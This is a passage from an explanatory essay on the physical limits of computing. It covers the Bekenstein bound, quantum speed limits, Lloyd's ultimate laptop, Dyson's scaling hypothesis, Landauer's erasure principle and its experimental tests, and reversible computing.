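As Casini concluded, the bound adds nothing to known physics. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) describes the physics behind it as simply quantum mechanics and special relativity. That makes the bound more secure, since anyone who accepts those two theories has to accept it. However, *Comment on the Bekenstein bound* (2018) points out that the states Casini used do not strictly exist for a region unless one ignores very short distances, and offers a different rigorous derivation. *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives a precise version for one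 field. All of these results assume that the object's own gravity is weak, as it is for brains and computers.

### What kinds of information does it restrict?

Even a proved bound on entropy is not automatically a bound on memory, because the entropy left after subtracting the vacuum's share can be negative, which makes no sense as a number of stored bits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, therefore asked how much information one person can communicate to another.

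In one thought experiment, Alice stands still and sends messages to Bob, who accelerates steadily. Signals from beyond a certain horizon never reach Bob. He also finds empty space faintly warm (the Unruh effect), and this warmth adds noise to the messages. Alice encodes a message by choosing which of $d$ types of particle to send.

Hayden and Wang found that the Bekenstein bound limits how many ordinary bits and qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) Bob can receive. It does not limit "zero-bits", which let Bob test whether Alice's quantum state matches any one candidate he picks, but not read out the state itself. Alice can send at least $\log_2 d$ zero-bits with each use of the channel, however strong the noise. This number grows without limit as $d$ increases, so the species problem returns for zero-bits.

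The limit applies again when Alice is confined too. If her region and Bob's overlap in a strip of width $L$, every capacity that Hayden and Wang considered is at most proportional to $L$ times the energy of the message. A computer that writes and reads its memory inside its own casing seems closer to this case, so zero-bits are unlikely to let it exceed the bound.

### How fast can a system change?

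A memory is of little use unless its contents can change. Two quantum states are fully distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart, as with a bit that is definitely 0 and one that is definitely 1. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs a time of at least

$$t \geq \frac{h}{4E}$$

to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here $E$ is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have.

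The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels $E_n$ with weights $p_n$ that add up to 1. Each part turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state at the start is

$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$$

which begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are fully distinguishable. For every $x \geq 0$, $\cos x \geq 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$. Applying this to each part of the sum gives

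$$\mathrm{Re}\,S \geq 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S$$

When $S$ is zero, its real and imaginary parts are also zero, so the inequality becomes $0 \geq 1 - 4Et/h$. The time $t$ must therefore be at least $h/4E$.

A system can reach this speed by swinging back and forth between two states. To run through a long series of mutually distinguishable states, it needs twice as long for each, or $h/2E$. Each extra joule therefore allows at most about $3 \times 10^{33}$ more new states a second. An older limit used the spread of the energy instead of its average, so it didn't rule out very high speeds in a system with a modest average energy, whose spread can be enormous.

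Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar figure in 1962. He combined $E = mc^2$ with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and obtained $c^2/h$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for each kilogram. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process about $10^{75}$ bits a second. Critics argued that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem has a firmer basis and permits a rate exactly four times as high.

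*Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) suggests that the logic gates in current superconducting quantum computers already work near the theorem's limit, if one counts only the energy that drives the operation. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) states that conventional chips are far slower than the theorem allows because each operation moves millions of electrons. It adds that most processes in living things are also slow by this standard, except some steps in photosynthesis.

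### The ultimate laptop

What if a computer could use all of its energy, including the energy in its mass? The physicist Seth Lloyd worked this out in 2000 for a machine of one kilogram and one litre. In Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, this "ultimate laptop" has $mc^2 = 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules to compute with. At $4E/h$ operations a second, it can perform

$$\frac{4 \times 9 \times 10^{16}}{6.6 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50}$$

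operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors does not help. A thousand processors with a thousandth of the energy each run a thousand times slower, and the total stays the same.

To estimate the memory, Lloyd calculated the greatest entropy that this much energy could have in one litre, treating it as pure radiation, and got about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits. He did not use the Bekenstein bound, which ordinary matter falls well short of. For the same mass in a one-litre sphere, that bound is around $10^{42}$ bits, some eleven orders of magnitude more, and as far as anyone knows, only a black hole reaches it.

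The laptop would contain radiation at about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". The pressure on its casing would be over a thousand times that at the centre of the Sun.

A computer also has to remove the information that its errors leave behind, and the laptop can shed it only as heat through its surface. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would give off $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

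Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes with the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. He then imagined compressing the kilogram until it became a black hole. Physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to determine whether anyone could program a black hole and read the answer from the radiation it emits.

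| One kilogram of | Bits | Operations a second | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | about $10^{25}$ | about $10^{40}$ | Intact atoms |
| Radiation in one litre | $2 \times 10^{31}$ | $5 \times 10^{50}$ | 600 million kelvin |
| Black hole | $4 \times 10^{16}$ | $5 \times 10^{50}$ | Evaporates in about $10^{-19}$ seconds |

The row for ordinary matter is the most relevant to anything people might build. Even intact atoms could in principle do about $10^{25}$ times the $10^{15}$ operations a second that Lawrence assumed for a human brain. But getting data in and out would be a problem. At $10^{12}$ bits a second, reading just $10^{23}$ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

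Limits this remote could still matter if progress were exponential. Going from $10^{15}$ operations a second to the ultimate laptop's $5 \times 10^{50}$ would take about 119 doublings, or less than 240 years at one doubling every two years.

### Does energy really limit computing speed?

Lloyd's figure depends on the assumption that each operation takes the computer to a new, fully distinguishable state. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 does this, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) presents a design for a quantum computer for which the assumption is false.

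Jordan's machine, which builds on a design by Richard Feynman, runs a program of $G$ steps. Its clock is a long row of positions with a marker that moves along it. Each hop forward carries out the next step of the program, and each hop back undoes the most recent one. The marker obeys quantum mechanics, so it can be spread over several positions at once. If it starts out concentrated near one position, nearly every hop puts the machine in a state distinguishable from the one before, and the theorem limits the machine much as Lloyd supposed.

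Jordan starts with the marker as a broad wave spread over about $G$ positions. He adds a stretch of idle steps before the program and another after it, so that the machine doesn't start with half the work already done. The wave then drifts from the first idle stretch, through the program, to the second. Because the wave is so broad, it overlaps almost entirely with its previous position each time it moves by one, so the machine's state hardly changes. Over the whole run, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the program has.

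A broad wave also needs little energy. In Jordan's basic design, the energy falls in proportion to $1/G^2$, while the speed in steps per second falls only in proportion to $1/G$. Steps per second per joule therefore grow in proportion to $G$, without limit. In one worked example, with $2G$ idle steps at each end, checking the machine at the right time gives the finished answer with a probability of at least 88 percent. The exact time of each step is very uncertain, but all the times shift together, so the steps still happen in the right order.

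None of this contradicts the Margolus-Levitin theorem, because the theorem limits how many distinguishable states a system can pass through, and a program can have many more steps than the number of such states. Similarly, *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) considers a slow type of quantum search that reaches a distinguishable state only once, at the end, so the theorem does not strictly bound the search.

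It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In the basic design, longer programs run more slowly in absolute terms. Getting ever higher speeds from a fixed amount of energy would require ever stronger forces between the machine's parts. Nobody knows whether some other design could avoid this, or whether a machine with so little energy could withstand noise.

Jordan himself doubts that the universe permits unlimited computing speed. He suggests that the limit comes from how densely a computer can pack its qubits and how fast signals can travel between them. With one qubit on each atom, neighbours are about $10^{-10}$ metres apart, and light takes $3 \times 10^{-19}$ seconds to travel between them. If each atom can take part in at most one operation in that time, a kilogram of $10^{25}$ atoms can perform at most about $3 \times 10^{43}$ operations a second. This rough limit would apply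 even to a machine like Jordan's.

Relativity offers a different trick, which is to slow down the user. Someone who leaves a computer running, accelerates away from it and meets it again later will have aged less than the computer has. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, show that the Unruh effect limits the gain, because harder acceleration makes empty space hotter. If the traveller can survive a temperature $T$ and experiences a time $\tau$, the computer's running time is longer by a factor $\alpha$, where

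$$\ln \alpha \leq \frac{\pi k T \tau}{\hbar}$$

At 300 kelvin the right-hand side is about $10^{14}$ for each second of the traveller's time, so the traveller would meet other obstacles long before this one. The result matters because some solutions of Einstein's equations appear to allow an infinite speed-up, and quantum effects prevent it in the cases that Borsten and Kim examine. Borsten and Kim leave out travellers who turn themselves into pure information and travel as a signal at the speed of light.

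### Large minds are slow to pull themselves together

Light-speed delay matters more for large computers than for dense ones. A signal takes at least $2R/c$ to cross a computer of radius $R$. In the ultimate laptop, each bit could flip about $10^{10}$ times while light crossed the machine. Its parts would therefore have to work almost entirely on local information, which suits problems that split into many independent pieces. A small machine is better for problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

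Light crosses a computer the size of a brain, with a radius of 7 centimetres, in about half a nanosecond, so the computer could combine information from all its parts up to two billion times a second. In a computer the size of the Earth, the crossing takes 42 milliseconds, which allows only about 24 crossings a second. If both used processors running at a billion cycles a second, a signal would take about half a cycle to cross the small computer and more than 40 million cycles to cross the large one.

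In exchange, the large computer has $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ times the volume. A computer's volume grows with the cube of its radius, while the time to cross it grows only in proportion to the radius.

Nerve signals travel at about 1 to 100 metres a second, far slower than light, and take between 1 and 140 milliseconds to cross a human brain. A computer as large as the Earth, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could therefore combine information from its whole volume about as quickly as a person does, even though it would have vastly more information to draw on.

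Delay also doesn't have to make the large computer worse at anything. It could contain many brain-sized computers, assign urgent problems to one of them, and communicate across the planet only for problems that can wait. But delay does rule out a single mind that is both very large and very fast as a whole. Resch sees the same trade-off in human teams, where a larger group knows more but takes longer to coordinate.

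### Everything the universe could compute

The largest conceivable computer is the observable universe. In 2002 Lloyd estimated how much it could have computed since the Big Bang. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) gives his result as at most $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits. A rough calculation gives a similar number of operations. The region within the distance light can cover in the age of the universe contains about $10^{52}$ kilograms of matter and energy. Each kilogram allows $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Multiplying the three gives about $2 \times 10^{120}$. Jordan's objection applies here too, because the calculation again treats every operation as a new distinguishable state.

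In 2004, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated how much information a civilisation could ever process. Astronomers had discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it continues to do so, distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach, so any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation at around $10^{-30}$ kelvin, and nothing can cool below that without a refrigerator, which itself needs energy. By Landauer's principle, this temperature sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Krauss and Starkman divided the available energy by this minimum and found that no civilisation could ever process more than about $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits. They added that computing power could not keep doubling at its familiar pace for more than about 600 years.

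The two totals are close, but they measure different things. Lloyd's is for past operations and comes from a limit on speed, while Krauss and Starkman's is for future operations and comes from a limit on energy.

### Dyson's scaling hypothesis

Before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson reached a much more hopeful conclusion. In his 1979 paper *Time Without End*, he asked whether life could survive for ever in a universe that expands and cools. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on a particular material, so a mind could move from flesh and blood into something better suited to the cold.

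Dyson's scaling hypothesis was about as close as anyone had then come to a physical law for all living things. Dyson supposed that if a creature were copied state by state, with every energy in it and the temperature of its surroundings multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, the copy would be alive and would have the same experiences at $\lambda$ times the speed. For example, a copy with half the energies, in surroundings at half the temperature, would think half as fast.

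As the creature cools, its power use falls faster than its speed of thought. Each thought produces the same amount of entropy at any temperature, so the heat given off per thought is proportional to the temperature. The rate of thought is also proportional to the temperature, so the power the creature needs is proportional to the temperature squared. At half the temperature, it thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power.

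This allows infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. A creature could live for a year at some temperature, then for two years at half that temperature, four years at a quarter, and so on. It would have the same number of thoughts in each stage, because the longer time makes up for the slower pace. But each stage would use half as much energy as the one before, so the total would never exceed twice the energy of the first year.

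Dyson noticed that a very cold creature would radiate too weakly to get rid of its waste heat fast enough. He therefore proposed that the creature hibernate for long periods, when it would stop thinking but keep radiating. He calculated that, with this change, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on the energy that the Sun gives off in a matter of hours.

Krauss and Starkman challenged Dyson's plan in 2000. The plan needs a universe that cools without limit, but accelerating expansion stops the cooling at around $10^{-30}$ kelvin. The energy needed for each thought then can't fall any further, so a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many thoughts. They also argued that the scaling would fail for quantum reasons even without acceleration. A finite system has separate energy levels, and once its surroundings are too cold to supply the energy to cross the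 smallest gap between them, it settles into its lowest state and stops computing. An alarm clock to end each hibernation would also use energy.

Dyson replied that a creature could avoid freezing in this way if it worked like an analogue device rather than a digital one and grew as the universe cooled, so that its energy levels moved closer together. That might preserve the scaling in a universe that cools for ever, but not in one where acceleration sets a minimum temperature, so the acceleration is the stronger of the two objections. Cosmologists do not know whether the acceleration will last for ever.

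Even if Dyson was right, his creature would not become more intelligent. Unless its memory also grew, it would have only finitely many possible states and would eventually repeat its thoughts. His hypothesis concerns how much energy each thought takes and does not limit how good the thoughts can be.

### More capacity is not the same as more intelligence

Christiano's argument for a ceiling on intelligence depends on finite limits on memory and on the number of operations. The Bekenstein bound limits memory, and it is about as certain as quantum theory can make it. The limit on operations is less secure. Jordan showed that it doesn't follow from energy alone, but it probably does follow once limits on density and signal speed are added. So the intelligence of a brain-sized object has a ceiling, and Resch was right to infer some bound on intelligence from bounds on computation. But these bounds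 are so far above anything that exists that we can learn almost nothing from them about how close human intelligence is to the maximum possible.

The bounds on storage and speed also don't measure how well a system uses its bits and operations. In 2020 a team found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time spread over many ordinary computers. The simplest method, trying every possible factor in turn, could take more than $10^{42}$ years even on a computer with the mass of the Earth running at Bremermann's limit. The team did better because mathematicians had found a cleverer method, and nobody could have used the bounds to predict how much better it would be.

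Özkural considers a system that learns the law behind some data by trying programs, shortest first, with no prior knowledge. Each extra bit in the law's description doubles the number of programs to search. With $10^{120}$ operations, Lloyd's total for the universe, the system can be sure of finding only laws that take up to about 400 bits to describe. A law of 1,000 bits would need around $10^{301}$ trials.

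If the same law breaks down into ten 100-bit parts, and the system can recognise each part when it finds it and build on it, the search takes only about $10^{31}$ trials. At one operation per trial, the ultimate laptop would finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

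## What is the least energy that computing costs?

The Margolus-Levitin theorem concerns the energy a computer has, which it need not use up. A frictionless pendulum, for example, can pass through the same series of states forever on the energy it started with. A computer uses up energy by dissipating it, which means turning it into heat that can no longer do work. In a 1949 lecture, John von Neumann suggested that every elementary act of information processing dissipates at least $kT \ln 2$. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that this minimum applies only to operations that discard information. A computer can avoid discarding most of the information it handles, so Landauer's minimum for a whole computation can be much lower than von Neumann's.

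### Erasing a one-particle memory

A box with a single gas molecule inside and a removable partition across the middle can store one bit. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. The box's walls stay at temperature $T$. Erasing the bit requires a procedure that leaves the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on.

One such procedure is to take out the partition, let the molecule roam through the whole volume $V$, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half. A single molecule in a volume $v$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/v$, so the work needed is

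$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

The molecule's average energy depends only on temperature and is the same at the end as at the start, so all of this work passes into the walls as heat. At 300 kelvin, that heat is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

The general argument for Landauer's principle covers other procedures too. Under the microscopic laws of physics, two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. So if a memory ends up as 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, its surroundings must end up in a different state in each case. If the two values were equally likely, the memory's entropy falls by $k \ln 2$. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so at temperature $T$ they must absorb at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat.

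Erasure can cost less on average if one value is more common than the other. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, describes a variant in which someone slides the partition slowly to the right before removing it, until the left part takes up a fraction $p$ of the box. Erasing a 0 then costs $-kT \ln p$, and erasing a 1 costs $-kT \ln (1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, the costs are about $0.11\,kT$ and $2.3\,kT$. If nine bits in ten are 0, the average is $0.33\,kT$, which is $kT \ln 2$ times the 0.47 bits of entropy in a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. No procedure can make both costs small, because the dissipations $D_0$ and $D_1$ must satisfy

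$$e^{-D_0/kT} + e^{-D_1/kT} \leq 1$$

If the two costs are equal, each is at least $kT \ln 2$.

Cooling the memory does not lower the total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit releases only a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin. But by Carnot's formula, a refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin must give off at least 100 times the heat it removes, so the total is at least as high as it would be without cooling.

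### Maxwell's demon and the value of a bit

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door between two chambers so that the fast ones collect on one side. This "demon" would create a temperature difference without doing any work, and an engine could run on that difference, violating the second law. A simple mechanical version fails because, as Marian Smoluchowski argued in 1912, a trapdoor light enough for one molecule to push open would jiggle so much from its own heat that molecules would pass through in both directions. His argument left open the possibility of a demon that measures and then acts.

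Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in 1929. His demon puts a partition into the box, finds out which side the molecule is on, and places a piston on the empty side. The molecule pushes the piston back until it can move through the whole box again. This expansion is the reverse of the compression described above, so the engine takes $kT \ln 2$ of heat from the walls and turns it all into work. The box is then in its original state, and the demon could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

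Szilard and, later, Léon Brillouin thought that the measurement must dissipate enough energy to uphold the second law. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, argued that a measurement can in principle dissipate no energy, and that the dissipation happens when the demon erases its memory. After each cycle, the memory still holds a bit recording where the molecule was. The demon must erase that bit to use the memory again, which dissipates at least the $kT \ln 2$ of energy it has just gained.

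Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda extended the result to imperfect measurements. If $I$ is the mutual information in bits between the system and the measurement result, the average work that anyone can extract is at most

$$\langle W \rangle \leq -\Delta F + I\,kT \ln 2$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy available for work at a fixed temperature. Over a full cycle, $\Delta F$ is zero. A demon that identifies the molecule's side correctly 90% of the time has about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so it can extract at most $0.53\,kT \ln 2$ of work per cycle.

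Sagawa and Ueda also showed that measuring and erasing together take at least $I\,kT \ln 2$ of work, though the split between them can vary. In a memory whose 0 state has more room than its 1 state, resetting to 0 can take less than $kT \ln 2$ of work, or even none. Writing a 1 then takes more work, because it squeezes the particle into a smaller space.

### Measuring the heat from one bit

Experimenters track a particle as known forces push it and calculate the work and heat from its path, because no thermometer can detect $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules directly.

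Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, measured the heat released by erasing one bit, using a glass bead two micrometres across suspended in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points created two wells where the bead could sit, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than $8\,kT$ to $2.2\,kT$, dragged the bead towards the right-hand well by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. This average fell towards the Landauer limit as they lengthened the cycles, up to about 40 seconds. Single cycles sometimes released less heat than the limit, but the average never fell below it.

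The test's weakness was that the bead ended up in the wrong well at least one time in 20. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum energy, only $0.37\,kT$ at a success rate of 90 percent, so the team had to correct for the failures.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They photographed a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds and applied voltages that pushed it as two wells separated by a $13\,kT$ barrier would. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was $0.71 \pm 0.03\,kT$, against a predicted $kT \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,kT$. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not push the particle to either side, so it could finish in either well. This took $0.05 \pm 0.03\,kT$, which is compatible with zero. The control makes the result much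 more convincing because it links the work to the loss of a state rather than to the handling of the particle.

Jun and colleagues count an earlier experiment as an indirect test. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues, including Sagawa and Ueda, built a version of Szilard's engine in which a particle jiggled in water on a potential shaped like a spiral staircase. Whenever they saw the particle jump up a step, they raised a barrier behind it, using information about its random motion to make it climb.

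The principle also has support from quantum systems. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports that a version with added quantum terms held for a single trapped ion. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, studied two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium, each 49 micrometres long and containing roughly 3,400 atoms. They raised a barrier between the clouds within two milliseconds and followed what happened for up to 65 milliseconds, using the interference pattern the clouds made when released. They then treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and checked the equation

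$$\frac{\Delta E}{kT} + \Delta S = \Delta I + \Delta D$$

The terms on the left are the energy the environment gains, divided by $kT$, and the system's change in entropy (in units of $k$). On the right, $\Delta I$ is the change in mutual information between the system and the environment, and $\Delta D$ is the change in how far the environment is from thermal equilibrium. The measurements agreed with theory. However, Aimet and colleagues did not erase a bit, and very little energy moved between the system and the environment. Their experiment confirms the equation behind Landauer's principle in a complicated quantum system, but it does not test the minimum of $kT \ln 2$.

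### Erasing quickly costs more

All these experiments approach the limit only when the erasure is very slow. Moving a particle through a fluid takes work against friction, and the friction grows with speed. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least average work needed to erase a bit in a time $\tau$, allowing any sequence of forces:

$$\ln 2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2D\tau} \;\leq\; \frac{W_{\min}}{kT} \;\leq\; \ln 2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{D\tau}$$

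Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the particle's position before erasure, and $D$ measures how quickly the particle diffuses. In the apparatus that Jun and colleagues used, $\sigma^2/D$ is about 3.7 seconds. Erasing a bit in that time takes between 0.5 and $2\,kT$ more than the Landauer limit, and erasing it 100 times faster takes between 50 and $200\,kT$ more.

The most energy-efficient way to perform a very fast erasure is to push the particle only just across the boundary and let it settle into the well afterwards. During the push, the particle travels half as far at half the speed, which cuts the friction loss to a quarter. The bead and particle experiments exceeded the Landauer limit by three to six times as much as the best method would have.

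In the formula, the extra energy needed for speed depends on the square of the distance the particle moves, so a memory a thousand times smaller could erase a million times faster with the same energy, even if its particle diffused no more quickly. Quantum mechanics may set a more basic energy requirement for speed. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) derives a correction for a single quantum particle that remains even when the particle interacts strongly with its surroundings, because reaching thermal equilibrium takes a minimum time. The natural scale for that time is $\hbar/kT$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$ seconds at room temperature.

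### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton has argued for two decades that nobody has properly derived Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2010), he objects that the piston procedure proves only that one wasteful method releases $kT \ln 2$ of heat, and that the waste comes from removing the partition. He also rejects the argument from entropy. A molecule that stores an unknown bit is in one half of the box both before and after the erasure, so the erasure only has to move it. Not knowing which half the molecule is in, he argues, does not add to the gas's thermodynamic entropy.

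James Ladyman and colleagues offer a different kind of proof, which assumes the second law. They couple an erasure to Szilard's engine and conclude that the erasure must use at least as much energy as the engine extracts. Norton responds that the idealised operations in this proof would also allow erasure that uses no energy. A device could check which side the molecule is on and, if it is on the right, slide it to the left without compressing it. Norton does not think such a device would work. He objects that the permitted operations contradict the second law, so a proof that relies on both establishes nothing.

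In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) replies that the device follows one path if it finds the molecule on the left and another if it finds it on the right. When the device returns to its starting condition, the two paths merge, which is an erasure. Norton answers that the notion of a computational path is vague, and that Bennett seems to be relying on an argument from entropy that Norton has already rejected. Ladyman and colleagues object that the device must keep a record of which procedure it ran. Norton replies that the device could set off a robot that needs no record once it has started and that resets itself as its last step. But the robot's two paths also merge, since it goes from two different conditions to the same one. The microscopic laws forbid this in a closed system, so the robot's surroundings must take up the difference,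 and Bennett's point seems to stand.

Myrvold's derivation avoids most of Norton's complaints. It assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory, and that the same sequence of external forces acts whatever bit the memory holds. Any device that checks the molecule therefore has to count as part of the system. Myrvold then considers a mixture of the two starting states and uses the fact that the microscopic laws preserve $-k\langle \ln \rho \rangle$, where $\rho$ is the probability density over all the states of memory and surroundings. The probabilities of 0 and 1 are only a tool for the proof and drop out of the final inequality for $D_0$ and $D_1$. *Shakin’ All Over* (2020) gives a version that also covers quantum systems and states that are not perfectly distinguishable.

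Norton (2025) adds in *Too Good to be True* that nobody has offered an erasure procedure that creates less than $k \ln 2$ of entropy when one value of the bit is more likely than the other. Myrvold's sliding partition appears to be such a procedure, at least if it can move with almost no dissipation.

Norton's more serious objection is that it can't. At the scale of molecules, every part of a machine jiggles, and a process with no net push behind it is as likely to run backwards as forwards. The odds that a step has been completed, as opposed to having slipped back, are

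$$\frac{P_{\text{done}}}{P_{\text{undone}}} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the total entropy the step creates. Odds of 20 to 1 require $3k$, more than four times Landauer's $k \ln 2$, whether or not the step erases anything.

Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"* that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts dissipation in the memory and the heat reservoirs around it, but not in the machinery that moves the partition. Norton counts all the dissipation, including the machinery's. The experimenters who used particles in water counted dissipation the way Myrvold does. Jun and colleagues, for example, left out the 5-milliwatt laser that lit their particle, although it emitted more than $10^{19}$ times the Landauer energy in 15 seconds.

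If Norton is right, the real minimum is higher than Landauer's. His objection is mainly a reason to doubt that a computer could avoid dissipation by never erasing anything.

### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three input combinations it received. If all four combinations are equally likely, two bits go in and 0.81 bits come out, so the gate discards 1.19 bits and must release at least $1.19\,kT \ln 2$ of heat on average.

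A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. With the third input set to 0, the third output is the AND of the other two:

| First two inputs | AND gate | Toffoli gate with third input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every row of the Toffoli column is different, so the input can always be worked out from the output, and a second Toffoli gate would restore it. With the third input set to 1, the gate computes NAND (the opposite of AND). Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, so a computer made of Toffoli gates can compute anything an ordinary one can.

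Such a computer soon fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would use the energy it was designed to save. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program forwards and keeps all the leftovers, copies the answer into a blank register, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run turns the leftovers into blank memory again without erasing them, leaving only the original input and the answer. This roughly doubles the number of steps. It also needs a lot of temporary memory, though later methods use much less but take more steps.

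Physicists have proposed two ways to build a machine like this. In the "ballistic" computer of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, perfectly elastic balls bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors, and the presence or absence of a ball represents a 1 or a 0. It would compute at full speed without dissipating energy. But small errors in the balls' paths roughly double at each collision, so an initial error of one part in $10^{15}$ would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions. Bennett notes that even tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomize the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions.

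Bennett's own "Brownian" computer uses the jiggling instead. Its parts interlock so that random motion can only carry it forwards or backwards along the path of the computation, and a weak force gives it a slight drift forwards. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works similarly. The energy needed per step is proportional to the force, so it approaches zero as the force weakens and the machine slows down.

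Norton disputes this too, arguing that Bennett overlooked the entropy created when a machine wanders freely along its path. The process resembles a gas expanding into empty space, a standard example of irreversibility. The objection is sound, but the energy dissipated per step can still be tiny. Suppose a program has $10^{12}$ steps and ends in an energy trap that holds the machine. For odds of 20 to 1 that the machine is in the trap rather than still on the path, the trap must be about $kT \ln(20 \times 10^{12})$ deep, or $31\,kT$ for the entire program. Erasing a single bit at each step would dissipate at least $7 \times 10^{11}\,kT$. However, the machine would be slow, since a random walk along a path of $10^{12}$ steps takes something like $10^{24}$ moves.

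### What errors and new data add back

A real computer makes errors, and correcting them brings back some of the energy use. To correct an error, the computer must record where it happened and later erase that record. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping by accident per step, the errors create about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ bits of entropy per bit per step, and removing that entropy releases at least about $2 \times 10^{-5} \, kT \ln 2$ of heat. Heat from error correction is also what would overheat Lloyd's ultimate laptop. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* suggests that error correction in a quantum computer would release still more heat, because of correlations between the qubits and their surroundings.

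Taking in new data also uses up blank memory, which is itself a resource. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, give the example of a memory that starts as a row of zeros. A reversible gate can copy any number of bits into it with as little heat as one likes, but the copied data replace the zeros. Bennett points out that a tape full of zeros has "fuel value", since an engine can extract up to $kT \ln 2$ of work for each bit as the tape becomes random. A machine that keeps taking in data must either keep finding blank memory or erase what it has, and a full account of its energy use includes both.

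The backward run can't eliminate this energy use, because data from outside are not the result of any computation the machine could undo. The minimum is small, however, at $3 \times 10^{-12}$ watts for overwriting a billion unpredictable bits a second at room temperature.

### Reversible hardware

Ordinary chips store a 1 by charging a small capacitor. Connecting a capacitor of capacitance $C$ to a fixed voltage $V$ turns $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ of energy into heat in the wiring, however low the wiring's resistance $R$. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time $t$ much longer than $RC$, the loss is only about $\frac{RC}{t}CV^2$. Raising the voltage over a time of $100RC$ therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 50. The circuit can recover most of the stored energy by lowering the voltage just as gradually, if the logic is reversible and some other part of the circuit still determines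 what the capacitor holds.

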